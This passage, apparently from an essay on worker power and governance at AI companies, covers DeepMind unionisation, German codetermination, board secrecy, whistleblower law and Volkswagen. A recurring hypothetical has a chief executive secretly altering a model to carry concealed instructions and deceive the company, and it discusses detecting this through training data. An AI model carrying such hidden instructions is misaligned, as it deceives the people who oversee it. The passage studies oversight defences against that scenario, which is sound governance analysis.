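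A strike to make Google cancel its Pentagon contract would therefore be legally weak, and Google could ask a court to stop it. A strike for the right to refuse military work would be legally stronger, because it concerns the work the strikers themselves must do.

The organisers have also discussed "research strikes", in which staff would keep working but avoid anything likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini. American law generally doesn't protect such partial strikes, but British law allows them after a proper ballot, although the employer may withhold pay. A research strike would take time to harm the company because it would affect the next model rather than the current one.

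The organisers think a dispute with staff would affect the company. The employees Steinhorn interviewed described researchers as hard to replace, and said DeepMind has had no layoffs in years because it is so worried about losing people. Fortune (2026) reported that Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, and three other senior figures left that August to found a startup, and that Hassabis gave up day-to-day control. DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had fallen from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. DeepMind therefore has reason to avoid a dispute with its remaining staff.

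Threatening to leave works less well for the London staff than for colleagues in California, where employers cannot enforce non-compete clauses. These clauses keep a departing employee from joining a rival for a time. British courts uphold them if they are reasonable, and DeepMind uses them, as TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* explains.

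Automation is the larger threat to the staff's bargaining power. As Davidson and colleagues warned, a company whose AI systems can do AI research needs its researchers less. Well before it could manage without them, it might use AI agents to keep part of its work going during a strike.

British law bars employment agencies from supplying temporary workers to replace strikers, but it does not stop an employer from giving the strikers' work to AI agents.

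The Obsolete newsletter ran a piece titled *AI worker power is near its peak*. DeepMind's organisers reason similarly, telling Steinhorn that staff should unionise before companies can claim that researchers too are replaceable. The argument is sound but limited, and it makes the terms of any agreement more important. A right to refuse work will weaken if it depends on the threat of a strike, because that threat will weaken too. Writing the right into each person's contract would make it last somewhat longer, at least for people who still have jobs.

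### The lifetime ban on criticism

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 and taken part in the union drive, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military contracts. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had stopped work the day after the April deal, using sick leave and holiday. Her employment contract contained a non-disparagement clause that barred her from criticising the company, with no end date. She criticised Google anyway and made the clause public.

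Colleagues checked their own contracts and found the same wording. Dozens joined an internal discussion, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Washington Post. A Google executive told staff that the company does not apply the restriction to people who have left, and a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer extend it beyond employment. Staff also wanted the company to change existing contracts. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that it had not done so by 5 November. By December the company was considering amending them, according to Steinhorn.

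The clause may be weaker than it looks, because British law voids any contract term that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, the legal name for whistleblowing. To qualify, the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show something specific, such as a crime, a danger to health or a breach of a legal obligation. Someone who thinks a lawful military contract is wrong, or that a model is being released too early, may not qualify. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that one employee suspected the clause was never meant to be enforced and existed "to basically intimidate people".

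A union could reduce that fear without a change in the law, because a union official who never signed the clause can criticise Google freely. The official would still have to learn the facts from someone who did sign it.

### A secret model built in London

Suppose the five engineers whom the chief executive asks to build a private model work in DeepMind's London office. If the 300 people who were seeking to join the CWU in 2025 did join, and are spread evenly through a staff of 1,200, there is about a 76% chance that at least one of the five is a member. The equivalent chance for the Alphabet Workers Union across Google's whole workforce was about 5%. The 76% figure is only a rough guide, because a chief executive who wanted secrecy would probably avoid known union members or give the job to another DeepMind office.

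A union member on the team could ask the union for advice, but would have to be careful about how much to reveal. Whistleblowing law most readily protects people who report to their employer. Telling a union usually counts as telling an outsider, which has to meet stricter conditions, unless the worker follows a procedure that the employer has authorised. Google could therefore make the union a safe channel by naming it in its whistleblowing policy. This would be a small burden on the company and would help the engineers more than anything the CAC can impose, but the published demands don't include it.

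The engineers would have a stronger legal position than colleagues who object to military work. Building a model that deceives the company for its chief executive's benefit would very likely involve a breach of the executive's legal duties, and employees need not obey an unlawful order. In *Morrish v Henlys* (1973), a British court found that a garage had unfairly dismissed a driver who refused to go along with falsified fuel records. A right to refuse on moral grounds would add protection where the order's legality was unclear, if it covered more than weapons and surveillance. But the project might still go ahead even if all five engineers used that right, because it protects only the person who refuses, and the chief executive could ask someone else.

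The unions could not hold up the work while anyone investigated. To strike lawfully, they would have to hold a ballot and then give ten days' notice, which would also warn the chief executive that the secret had been discovered. Recognition would also give staff no say in who runs the company. British law gives employees no right to a board seat, and Alphabet is an American company. One DeepMind researcher nonetheless told Nolan that a union might win staff a place in ethics reviews, in decisions about deployment, "or even on the Alphabet board".

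## How German codetermination works and what studies find

German law already gives employees the board seats that the DeepMind researcher hoped a union might win. Employee and union representatives hold up to half the seats on the board that appoints and dismisses a large company's executives. Staff at each workplace can also elect a works council, a separate body with rights over how they work. Many European countries have employee directors, but they usually hold only 20% to 40% of the seats, as Jäger, Noy and Schoefer explain in their evidence review, *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2021).

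### Ten seats out of twenty

A German stock corporation has two boards. The executive board runs the business, and the supervisory board chooses the executives, oversees them and sets their pay. The *Drittelbeteiligungsgesetz* (One-Third Participation Act, 2004) gives employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board once the company has more than 500 employees. The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) raises their share to half once it has more than 2,000. The board then has 12, 16 or 20 members, depending on the size of the workforce.

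On a board of 20, shareholders choose ten members. Of the other ten, seven work for the company and three represent trade unions. One of the seven must be a senior manager, nominated by other senior managers. In companies with more than 8,000 employees, delegates usually elect the ten staff-side members on the staff's behalf, while in smaller ones the staff vote directly.

A chief executive cannot vote an employee director off the board, because that takes a three-quarters majority of the staff or their delegates. A director who is dismissed from their ordinary job loses their seat, but the Act forbids companies to punish people for their work on the board.

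Shareholders keep an advantage through the chair. If two-thirds of the board cannot agree on a chair, the shareholders' members choose one, and the employees' members choose the deputy. If an ordinary vote ends in a tie, the board votes again, and if that vote also ties, the chair gets an extra vote, which the deputy never has.

Dismissing an executive takes longer. Suppose the ten employee members want to dismiss the chief executive and the ten shareholder members do not.

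1. The board votes. The motion needs two-thirds of all members, which means 14 votes. It gets 10 and fails.
2. A committee made up of the chair, the deputy and one more member from each side has a month to make a proposal.
3. The full board votes again, and 11 votes are now enough. The result is still 10 to 10.
4. The board votes once more, and this time the chair has two votes. The chair uses both to keep the chief executive, who survives by 11 to 10.

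If the shareholders' side wanted to dismiss the chief executive and the employees' side opposed it, the shareholders' side would prevail through the same procedure. The employees can therefore delay a dismissal, but they cannot force or prevent one on their own.

However, the employee members need only one shareholder member to side with them for the motion to pass in the second ballot, by 11 to 9. They need two if the senior manager among them sides with the chief executive. On a board of 20 without employee members, the chief executive's opponents would have to persuade 11 people chosen by the shareholders. Codetermination helps them much less where the chief executive also controls the company's shares, because all ten shareholder members, probably including the chair, then owe their seats to the person they are judging.

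Under the *Stock Corporation Act* (1965), the board can dismiss an executive early only for good cause, such as a gross breach of duty, an inability to manage the company or a vote of no confidence by the shareholders. Secretly making the company's model serve the chief executive would almost certainly count as a gross breach of duty, if the board could prove it.

Under the same Act, the executives must report regularly to the supervisory board on the company's plans and finances, and the board can inspect the books and hire experts. Any single member can demand a report on the company's affairs, which goes to the whole board. An employee director who hears a rumour about a secret model could therefore require the executives to report on it without first winning a board vote.

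It is harder for employees to require the board's consent in advance. The company's articles or the supervisory board must list the types of transaction for which executives need the board's approval. Large investments are the usual example, but a board could add any retraining that changes whose interests a model serves. Adding it takes an ordinary majority, so the chair's extra vote could defeat the proposal even if every employee representative supported it.

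### What a works council can decide

The staff of any workplace with at least five employees can elect a works council. Works councils date from a 1920 law of the Weimar Republic, according to Hogan Lovells' *Works Constitution in Germany* (2025). Many workplaces have none because the staff have to organise the election themselves, and works councils cover only about 40% of German workers. The *Works Constitution Act* (2001) gives the councils rights of three strengths, and a 2021 reform extended each to AI.

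- Information: the employer must give the council the documents it needs for its work. For an AI tool this duty lasts as long as the project does, according to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026). The EU's AI Act separately requires employers to inform the council before they put a high-risk AI system into use in the workplace.
- Consultation: an employer that plans to use AI in its work processes must discuss the effects on staff with the council, early enough for the council's suggestions to make a difference. The employer still decides.
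- Consent: the employer may not introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance unless the council agrees. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. In larger workplaces, the council must also agree to guidelines for selecting people to hire, transfer or dismiss, even if an AI system draws them up.

If the works council and the employer cannot agree on a matter that needs the council's consent, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a neutral person chairs it. The council can therefore delay a monitoring system until the committee rules on it, which no union at Google can do.

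The 2021 reform also made it easier for works councils to call in outside experts on AI. Councils previously had to show that they needed an expert. The law now treats one as necessary whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, as Luther's *The implications of mobile working and artificial intelligence for works constitution law* explains. The employer pays, according to the CHRO Association's *German AI Works Toolkit*, a guide for companies. The council and the employer still have to agree on the expert and the cost.

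These rights protect employees from the AI that their employer uses on them. A labour court in Hamburg interpreted them narrowly in January 2024. A company had let its staff use ChatGPT at work through their private accounts and had issued guidelines for doing so, and the works council asked the court to stop it. The court refused, reasoning that the employer was not monitoring staff because it could not see what they did in their private accounts, and that rules about how to carry out the work did not need the council's consent.

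The council has much less say over what the company makes. A German AI company could sell a model to an army, or change whose instructions the model follows, without the council's consent. In companies with more than 100 employees, the council appoints an economic committee, which receives information about production and investment plans unless this would endanger trade secrets. The council can also propose changes to those plans to protect jobs. The employer can reject these proposals, but it must discuss them and explain any rejection, which is more than Lucas Aerospace's management did for its stewards.

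An AI company's products and workplace tools overlap more than a car maker's do. If its engineers write and review code with the model it sells, a works council could bring in a paid expert to assess that model. The expert's job would be to find out how the model affects the staff, and the company could resist broader questions.

### What the studies measured

Economists have mostly studied whether codetermination makes workers richer or firms poorer. In 1979 Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with a share of control would turn the firm's assets into income for themselves until investors stopped providing capital.

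A German reform in 1994 made it possible to test this. Until then, nearly all stock corporations had to give employees a third of the supervisory board, however small the company. Parliament abolished the rule for small companies incorporated on or after 10 August 1994 but kept it for older ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared companies founded in the two years before that date with those founded in the two years after. The reform changed who sat on the boards of small listed companies, where employees held 29% of the seats in the older group and about 3% in the younger one.

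Employee directors made no measurable difference to wages. After the economists adjusted for differences between workers, companies with employee directors paid 0.4% to 2.3% more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The prediction that these companies would invest less also failed, because they had more fixed capital than the others. Their output per worker was 2% to 8% higher.

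The study compares companies where employees hold a third of the board seats with companies where they hold none. Most of these companies have fewer than 500 employees, so the study cannot show the effect of giving employees half the seats in a large company. It also leaves out research firms, because the law exempts organisations with scientific aims.

Finland introduced a weaker form of representation in 1991. Staff in companies with at least 150 employees gained a right to be heard by management, usually through an advisory council agreed between the two sides. Without an agreement, employees could claim 20% of the seats on a board or management group. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared companies above and below the 150-employee line before and after the law. Output per worker rose by about 7%. The share of employees who lost their jobs and had no other to go to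 fell by two percentage points a year, during a severe recession. Employees were no less likely to leave for another job, although Hirschman's theory of exit and voice suggests that people who can complain should quit less often.

Finnish employee directors have no say in choosing or dismissing managers or in setting their pay. The Finnish results therefore suggest that companies benefit from hearing their staff, but they don't show what happens when staff can remove a chief executive.

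In *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (2020), Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues followed workers in Norway who changed jobs between 2004 and 2014. People who moved to a firm with employee directors gained 4% in pay compared with former colleagues who moved between firms without them. But firms with employee directors also tend to be larger and more unionised, and such firms pay better anyway. The gain disappeared once the economists accounted for size and unionisation. Wages also did not jump at the firm size where employees gain the right to board seats, although the share of firms with employee directors did.

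Evidence from other countries is similar. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) examines a 2015 change in French law that required firms with more than 1,000 employees to have employee directors. Labour relations are much more hostile in France than in Germany or Finland, yet the French results resemble those from the other two countries, according to *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026). The 2021 review also looked at ten national reforms since 1960 and found no clear effect on wages, productivity or growth.

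These studies don't measure whether employee directors catch or deter misconduct by a company's leaders. Such directors could have no effect on pay and still expose a fraud. The 1994 reform might allow a direct test, by comparing how often executives of the older and younger companies faced prosecution. The results would be hard to interpret, because a board that catches more wrongdoing also produces more recorded cases. Scandals have occurred both with and without employee representatives on the board. Volkswagen had ten on its supervisory board while it was cheating on emissions tests. Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion turned out not to exist, had no employee representatives on its board.

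The surveys of employee directors are more relevant to a secret project, and their results are discouraging. Fewer than 5% of those in Finland believed they could affect strategic decisions, according to the review by Jäger, Noy and Schoefer. Employee representatives in several countries said that managers made such decisions in private and presented them only after settling them. The Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace* describes codetermination arrangements as mostly friendly forums for sharing information, which do not substantially change high-level decisions.

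There are two reasons to interpret this cautiously. First, these directors usually hold a minority of seats, and the review leaves open what effect stronger arrangements such as Germany's have. Second, even a director with no influence over strategy may be able to act on proof of wrongdoing, because the other directors have their own legal duties and would find such proof hard to ignore.

### Which AI companies the law would reach

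German codetermination law does not cover the boards of Anthropic, OpenAI or Alphabet, because it applies only to companies in German legal forms. If one of them had a German subsidiary with more than 2,000 employees, the staff could fill half of the subsidiary's supervisory board. That board would oversee the local managers, who probably know little about how the parent company trains its models. A works council in a Munich or Berlin office would have full rights, but only over that office.

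Codetermination law would cover a German AI company, but only its employees in Germany could vote for the board. A shareholder of the travel company TUI, which had about 10,000 employees in Germany and almost 40,000 elsewhere in the EU, challenged this restriction. The European Court of Justice upheld it in 2017. If a German AI company did its most sensitive research in London or San Francisco, the researchers there would have no vote.

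SAP, Europe's largest software company, has worked under codetermination for decades, and employees fill nine of the 18 seats on its supervisory board. But it had no works council until 2006, more than 30 years after its founding. When three employees backed by the union IG Metall called for one, about nine in ten of the staff at a meeting voted against it. The law did not require majority support, so the three could still ask a court to start the election, and SAP then went ahead with it. Well-paid software engineers may not want formal representation until they have a grievance, such as the serious one the DeepMind staff had.

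SAP became a European company (SE), a legal form available throughout the EU, in 2014. A company that adopts this form negotiates employee representation with its staff. If they cannot agree, employees generally keep the share of board seats they had before. SAP's staff kept half the seats, but these no longer all go to employees in Germany. In 2022 the European Court of Justice ruled that a company converting to an SE must also keep separate elections for union candidates if national law had required them.

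The same protection can work against employees by preserving a low share of board seats. If a German start-up becomes an SE while it has 400 employees, its staff begin with no board seats and may still have none when the company reaches 5,000. The European Court of Justice held in 2024 that an SE founded without employees does not have to negotiate later merely because it takes control of companies that have employees.

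This matters more for AI companies than for most, because they can become powerful while they are still small. A company with 450 employees might train one of the world's best models without having to give its staff any board seats. If AI agents replaced enough people to bring a company's workforce below 2,000, the employees' share of an ordinary German board would drop from half to a third. Staff would lose these seats at about the time Davidson and colleagues expect them to lose their bargaining power.

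An AI company might also claim an exemption. The 1976 Act does not apply to companies that "directly and essentially" pursue scientific aims, or to those whose purpose is to inform people and express opinions, such as newspapers. A company that earns its money by selling access to models would probably struggle to qualify, even if it describes its mission as scientific. It might have a better chance if it moved its research into a separate company. If that company qualified, the ordinary rules on board seats would not cover the researchers who build the models. Works councils also have weaker rights in organisations with these exempt purposes.

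### The American bills

Democratic senators introduced two bills in 2018 that would bring employee directors to the United States, but neither has become law. The Reward Work Act would give employees a third of the board seats in every listed company. The Accountable Capitalism Act would give them at least 40% in companies with annual receipts above $1 billion, listed or not.

The second bill would apply to all the leading American AI companies, and it would be hard to reconcile with how some of them already choose directors. Employees would fill three of Anthropic's seven board seats (40%, rounded up), and the trust can choose the other four, which would leave no seats for the other shareholders. Anthropic would have to enlarge the board or reduce the trust's share. OpenAI's non-profit foundation would have to give up control of 40% of the seats on OpenAI's board.

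If employees held 40% of the seats on a board of ten, their four directors would have to persuade two of the other six to dismiss a chief executive.

Works councils would face an older obstacle in Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act, which forbids employers to dominate or support a labour organisation. Congress wanted to stop companies from setting up unions they controlled, but the rule also blocks most arrangements resembling a works council, even where management and staff both want one. An American AI company that wanted to give staff more than board seats would therefore have to be careful about setting up a staff committee to negotiate over how it uses AI at work.

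### The five engineers in a German company

Suppose the chief executive in the test runs a large German company, with a board of 20 and a works council at the site where the five engineers work. The council represents everyone at the site, union member or not, except senior executives. In an office of 1,200 people, roughly the size of DeepMind's in London, it would have 15 members. The chance that one of them is among the five engineers is about 6%, so the council would probably learn of the project only if an engineer came forward.

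The works council might get another chance when the altered model replaces the standard one in internal use. The company is then using the altered model on its employees, and the model can probably record what each of them does. A well-drafted agreement with the council would require the company to announce every change to such a system. To hide the alteration, the chief executive would have to break the agreement or describe the change falsely.

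If the council became suspicious, it could call in its expert. The expert would probably need access to the training data, like the successful teams in the experiment by Marks and colleagues. The company would probably object that a works council does not need training data to do its job, and a court might agree.

An engineer who refused to take part would be better protected from dismissal in Germany than in London or California. Before dismissing someone, a German employer must tell the works council why, or the dismissal is void. The chief executive could invent a reason, but the engineer could give the council a different account. If the council objects on one of the grounds listed in the law, an employee who challenges the dismissal can usually keep working until the court decides.

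The council could also cause a significant delay. German courts can order an employer to stop using monitoring technology that the council never approved, and such an order might end the staff's access to the altered model. It would not stop the five engineers from finishing their work or the chief executive from keeping a private copy.

The supervisory board would decide whether to remove the chief executive. Its employee members often also sit on the works council, so they do not depend entirely on management's reports, some of which the altered model would by now be drafting. Any one of them could demand an explanation from the executives and insist on a board meeting within two weeks. If the employee members were united and had good evidence, they would need one vote from the shareholders' members. But unless 14 of the 20 board members agreed at once, the chief executive could stay in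 office for another month while the altered model kept working on its own successor.

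## What an employee director may tell colleagues: the Grøngaard and Bang case

An employee director who heard about the altered model would soon need help from people outside the boardroom, such as an engineer to examine it or a union official to advise on the next step. But directors have to keep company secrets, and in a publicly traded company, sharing inside information can be a crime. A Danish criminal case about two conversations between a director and the head of his union lasted until 2009.

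### Two conversations about a merger

Knud Grøngaard sat on the board of RealDanmark, a listed financial group with almost 7,000 employees, as a member elected by the staff. He also represented Finansforbundet, the financial workers' union, on a committee that it had set up with the company. Allan Bang was the union's general secretary. The European Court of Justice set out what happened in 2000 in its judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Communities' *Grongaard & Bang* (2005):

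- 23 August: after an extraordinary board meeting, Grøngaard told Bang that RealDanmark planned merger talks with Danske Bank, another large Danish bank.
- 28 August to 4 September: Bang told his two deputies and a colleague named Christensen, who bought about €48,000 of RealDanmark shares on 31 August.
- 26 September: Grøngaard went back to Bang for help in dealing with the effects on staff. They discussed the timetable and the expected rise in the share price, which they understood to be 60% to 70%.
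- 27 and 28 September: Bang passed some of this on to the head of the union's secretariat and to Christensen, who bought another €214,000 of shares the next day.
- 2 October: the companies announced the merger, and RealDanmark's shares rose by some 65%. Christensen made about €180,000 and later received a six-month prison sentence for insider dealing.

Prosecutors charged Grøngaard and Bang with disclosing inside information, meaning non-public information that would probably move a listed company's share price. The maximum penalty was 18 months in prison. A 1989 European directive banned such disclosures except in the normal course of a person's employment, profession or duties. A Copenhagen court asked whether that exception covered a director talking to his union.

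The European judges answered that the exception covered a disclosure only if it was closely linked to the director's duties and strictly necessary for carrying them out. National courts had to interpret the exception narrowly and consider how sensitive the information was. News of a merger is usually very sensitive, and each additional person who hears it might exploit it. Every disclosure in a chain therefore needs its own justification, so Bang could not rely on Grøngaard's reasons when he told Christensen. The judges left much of the answer to Danish law, which defines an employee director's duties.

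Two Danish courts found Grøngaard guilty and fined him 5,000 kroner (about €670), but the Supreme Court acquitted him in May 2009. According to the law firm Gorrissen Federspiel's *The duty of secrecy of employee representatives* (2010), the Supreme Court held that an employee director can generally discuss a merger that matters to employees with the head of the union. This merger affected 20,000 of the union's 50,000 members and threatened up to 3,500 jobs, and Grøngaard had wanted to discuss what position to take on it. Gorrissen Federspiel concluded that employee directors may consult their union when a matter is significant for employees and the conversation helps the directors represent them.

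Concealed instructions in a model might not lead to job losses. A director who told the union about them would therefore find it harder than Grøngaard did to show a link to employees' interests, even though concealing them is much worse than planning a merger.

### The rule that applies now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, replaced the old directive but kept the exception in almost the same words. In 2022 the European Court of Justice applied the Grøngaard test to the new version of the exception, as Mondaq's *The alchemy of journalism turning market rumours into inside information* explains. The case concerned a journalist who had told a regular source about a forthcoming article on takeover rumours. According to the court's *Freedom of the press* (2022), such a disclosure is lawful if it is necessary for journalism and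 proportionate.

The Regulation covers companies whose shares or other securities trade on a European venue, or that have applied for them to trade there. It applies wherever the disclosure takes place. It covers SAP and probably Alphabet, whose shares also trade in Germany. An AI company with no traded securities falls outside it, although its directors still owe the company confidentiality. At a listed company, news that the chief executive had secretly altered the best model would almost certainly be inside information.

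### Loyalty and secrecy in German law

German employee directors, like shareholder representatives on the board, owe their loyalty to the company as a whole. In *Verschwiegenheit*, a guide for new board members published by the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, Leuchters and Gieseke (2023) explain that the company's interest includes its employees' interests. A director deciding whether something is confidential may therefore consider the staff's need to know it.

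Board members must keep the company's secrets even after they leave. *Verschwiegenheitspflicht* (Köstler, 2010), an earlier guide from the same foundation, defines a secret as a fact that only a closed circle knows and whose disclosure would harm the company. A director who reveals one may have to pay damages. The board can also vote, by a simple majority, to ask a court to remove the director for good cause. Deliberate disclosure is a crime, punishable at a listed company by up to two years in prison.

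Prosecutors can prosecute a supervisory board member only if the executives ask them to. The chief executive in the test would therefore have a say in whether the director who exposed the scheme was prosecuted. As of 2010, Köstler knew of no such prosecution and no award of damages. Gorrissen Federspiel suspects that Danish cases are rare because employers and authorities seldom find out.

In a 1975 case about the chemical company Bayer, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that companies cannot use their own rules to make the duty of secrecy stricter, for employee members or anyone else on the board. A company's articles, a majority of the board or its chair cannot make something secret that the law does not. The court also rejected a general ban on revealing what the board had discussed, but it protected other members' votes and confidential remarks because people would otherwise be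 afraid to speak openly. If the executives call something confidential, a director must take the warning seriously but still has to judge the matter independently.

The Bayer ruling also recognised that the company's own interest can sometimes require a director to discuss a board matter more widely, even in public, for example to counter rumours. A director could therefore argue that the company has no interest in protecting a scheme against itself. The chief executive would reply that the news would ruin the company's reputation, which is the kind of harm secrecy is meant to prevent.

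### Secrecy between the board and the works council

Works councils have a separate and narrower duty of secrecy. It covers only business secrets that the employer has expressly told them to keep and has a lawful and legitimate interest in keeping secret. Works councillors may share even these secrets with employee directors.

Employee directors cannot do the same in return. In 2008 the Federal Labour Court ruled on the dismissal of a director, also a works councillor, who had told the council about a coming takeover that the board had treated as confidential. The judges said that even directors who sit on the works council must generally keep secrets from it. But another court had already removed him from the board, so he could no longer repeat the offence, and the Labour Court rejected his dismissal from his ordinary job for that reason.

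Köstler objects that works councillors have their own duty of secrecy, so telling them is very different from telling the whole workforce. German courts made that distinction as early as 1930. Leuchters and Gieseke accept the stricter rule but suggest that a director who also sits on the works council's economic committee can ask management open questions there, as long as the questions don't give the secret away. The committee then reports the answers to the council. In the test, a director could ask whether anyone had recently changed the models that staff use, and the chief executive would have to admit it, refuse to answer or lie.

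### Delaware and Britain

Delaware has no special secrecy rule for employee directors, but a director's duty of loyalty there includes keeping the board's confidences. Its courts have sometimes allowed a director to share information with the investor who put them on the board. A company that gave its staff board seats could give those directors a similar written right to consult a staff body.

American insider-trading law is more lenient toward people who pass on information to expose wrongdoing. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the Supreme Court cleared an analyst who had spread word of a huge insurance fraud. The former company officer who told him wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing personally.

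British directors must promote the company's success for its shareholders as a whole, taking employees' interests into account. They must also exercise independent judgement, so they could not simply follow a union's instructions. Britain kept its own version of the European disclosure rule, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), including the exception for people doing their jobs.

### What the director could do about the secret model

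Suppose one of the five engineers tells a works councillor at a German AI company, and the councillor tells an employee director. The director has seven options:

1. Question the executives. This is generally lawful but would warn the chief executive. Board members can always talk to one another first, and Leuchters and Gieseke point out that they may have to keep a discussion of an executive's suspected misconduct secret from the executives.
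2. Demand a report. This carries little legal risk, but the chief executive would help to write the answer and would have time to destroy evidence.
3. Seek a board vote. This is lawful too, though a vote of disapproval does not bind the executives, according to lecture notes from a German university, FAU's *Aktien- und GmbH-Recht* (2026). The board can record its disagreement in its comments on the company's annual management report. To stop the chief executive, it would have to vote for dismissal.
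4. Take legal advice. The Bayer ruling expressly allows directors to consult outside experts if they choose them carefully. A lawyer already has a professional duty of secrecy, while a union expert must first promise to keep the matter confidential. The director should probably do this before anything else.
5. Go to a regulator. This becomes risky if whistleblower law does not apply. In a case from the 1980s, two employee directors contacted the Federal Cartel Office without telling the rest of the board. In proceedings over their removal, a Frankfurt court stressed the need for trust between board members.
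6. Tell staff. This would probably break the duty of secrecy. A Munich court once treated a director who had spoken at staff meetings leniently, partly because the information had stayed inside the company. At a listed company, each listener could trade on the news as Christensen did.
7. Tell the press. This carries the greatest risk, and a director would need to meet the strictest conditions in whistleblower law to be safe.

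### Where whistleblower law protects directors

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), protects supervisory board members as well as ordinary employees. A director who reports a breach through the permitted channels is not liable for breaking secrecy if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary. They may go to a public authority without first reporting internally. If the company then demotes or dismisses them, it must prove it was not retaliating.

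The Directive protects someone who goes public in three situations:

- They have already reported to an authority, which has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
- They reasonably believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because the damage could be irreversible.
- They reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

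A chief executive who can have a model secretly altered can probably have its records altered too, so the director in the test might qualify under the last of these.

The larger difficulty is that the Directive covers only breaches of EU law in certain fields, such as product safety, data protection and the security of computer networks. A chief executive's betrayal of the company is not in itself covered. The director could argue that a model which secretly reads staff messages breaches data protection law. The Directive also protects people who reasonably but mistakenly believed that it applied.

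Other laws fill part of the gap. Germany's whistleblower act of 2023 covers any criminal offence, which might include breach of trust if the scheme cost the company money. The EU's AI Act extends the Directive to breaches of the AI Act, but it is less clear how far the Act applies to a model used only internally.

The Directive leaves workers' consultations with their unions to national law, so it would not clearly protect a conversation like Grøngaard's with Bang. It also doesn't change the rules on classified information, so the director could lose much of the Directive's protection if the secret model were part of a classified government project.

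### Should directors be freer to talk?

Defenders of secrecy argue that executives tell boards more when they trust directors not to leak. Germany's corporate governance code also links open discussion to confidentiality. Shareholder representatives who expected leaks could also settle matters among themselves before the employee representatives arrived. The RealDanmark case shows that the risk of leaks is real, since Christensen began trading within about a week of Grøngaard's first conversation with Bang.

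But the staff who elect directors can also vote to recall them, and it is hard to do that sensibly without knowing what the directors have done. Secrecy also makes it harder for directors to get technical help, which most would need to find a concealed instruction in a model's training data. The benefit of secrecy may be smaller than its defenders suppose, because the surveys of employee directors found that managers often settled strategy in private anyway. In the test, the chief executive is hiding the project from the whole board, so a promise of secrecy would not have persuaded the chief executive to reveal it.

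One remedy would be a defined exception for serious public danger. Lawmakers could borrow the Directive's wording about danger to the public interest and drop the requirement that the conduct break EU law in a listed field. The director might first have to tell a regulator and an independent technical expert, and could tell staff or the press only if neither acted within a fixed time.

The main objection is that people disagree about what is dangerous. Many of DeepMind's staff would say that Google's Pentagon contract is, and executives would hesitate to discuss any contested project with a director who might publicise it. A narrower exception could apply only to evidence that an executive had secretly altered a model to deceive the company. German companies could not adopt such an exception in their articles, because the law fixes the duty of secrecy, but a Delaware company could write it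 into its agreements with directors.

A smaller reform would let employee directors share secrets with works councillors, who already have a duty to keep them. German executives have the power to release information from secrecy, so they could also agree that any director may show a suspicious model to an outside expert, but they would have to do so before any of them had something to hide.

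## Volkswagen: a strong works council that did not check management

A right to consult colleagues or experts helps only if employee directors know that something is wrong and are willing to challenge the executives. Volkswagen's employee directors had more formal power than those at almost any other large company. In 2005 the public learned that management had been secretly paying the head of the works council, and in 2015 it learned that the company had cheated on emissions tests for years.

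### Who controls the board

Employees fill the usual ten of 20 seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board, but the shareholders' side is unusual. When the emissions scandal broke, the Porsche and Piëch families held 50.7% of the votes and controlled five seats. Lower Saxony, the German state where Volkswagen is based, held 20% of the votes and filled two seats. These figures come from *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2016), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the corporate governance scholar Charles Elson and two co-authors.

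The families held a much larger share of Volkswagen's votes than of its equity. Their holding company owned 31.5% of the equity, but other investors owned half of the holding company through non-voting shares, so the families bore only about 16% of any loss.

The Volkswagen Act, a 1960 law written for this one company, gives the state and the employees further power. Major shareholder resolutions need more than 80% of the votes, which gives Lower Saxony what openDemocracy calls a blocking minority. Two-thirds of the supervisory board, or 14 members, must approve building or relocating a plant. Any seven members can therefore block this, and the chair's extra vote cannot override them.

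Lower Saxony's politicians want jobs in the state, so they often side with the employees. Together the two groups have 12 votes, one more than is needed to dismiss a chief executive in the later rounds of voting. openDemocracy reports that some observers call the result "co-management".

The alliance showed its strength in April 2015, when Ferdinand Piëch, the board's chair and a former chief executive, tried to force out the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. *Germany's corporate governance problem* (Hartwich, 2015) recounts that the board's steering committee did not back him. Winterkorn had the support of Piëch's cousin Wolfgang Porsche, Lower Saxony's premier Stephan Weil and the head of the works council, Bernd Osterloh. Piëch resigned instead. Labour had helped keep Winterkorn in office, and five months later he had to resign over the emissions fraud.

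### How Hartz paid Volkert

In 1993 Volkswagen was close to collapse and expected to cut 30,000 jobs. Peter Hartz, the executive in charge of personnel, avoided the layoffs by introducing a four-day week at lower pay, with the works council's agreement. Klaus Volkert, who led the council and sat on the supervisory board, had recommended Hartz for the job. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) described what happened next in its judgment on Volkert's appeal, *BGH 5 StR 521/08* (2009).

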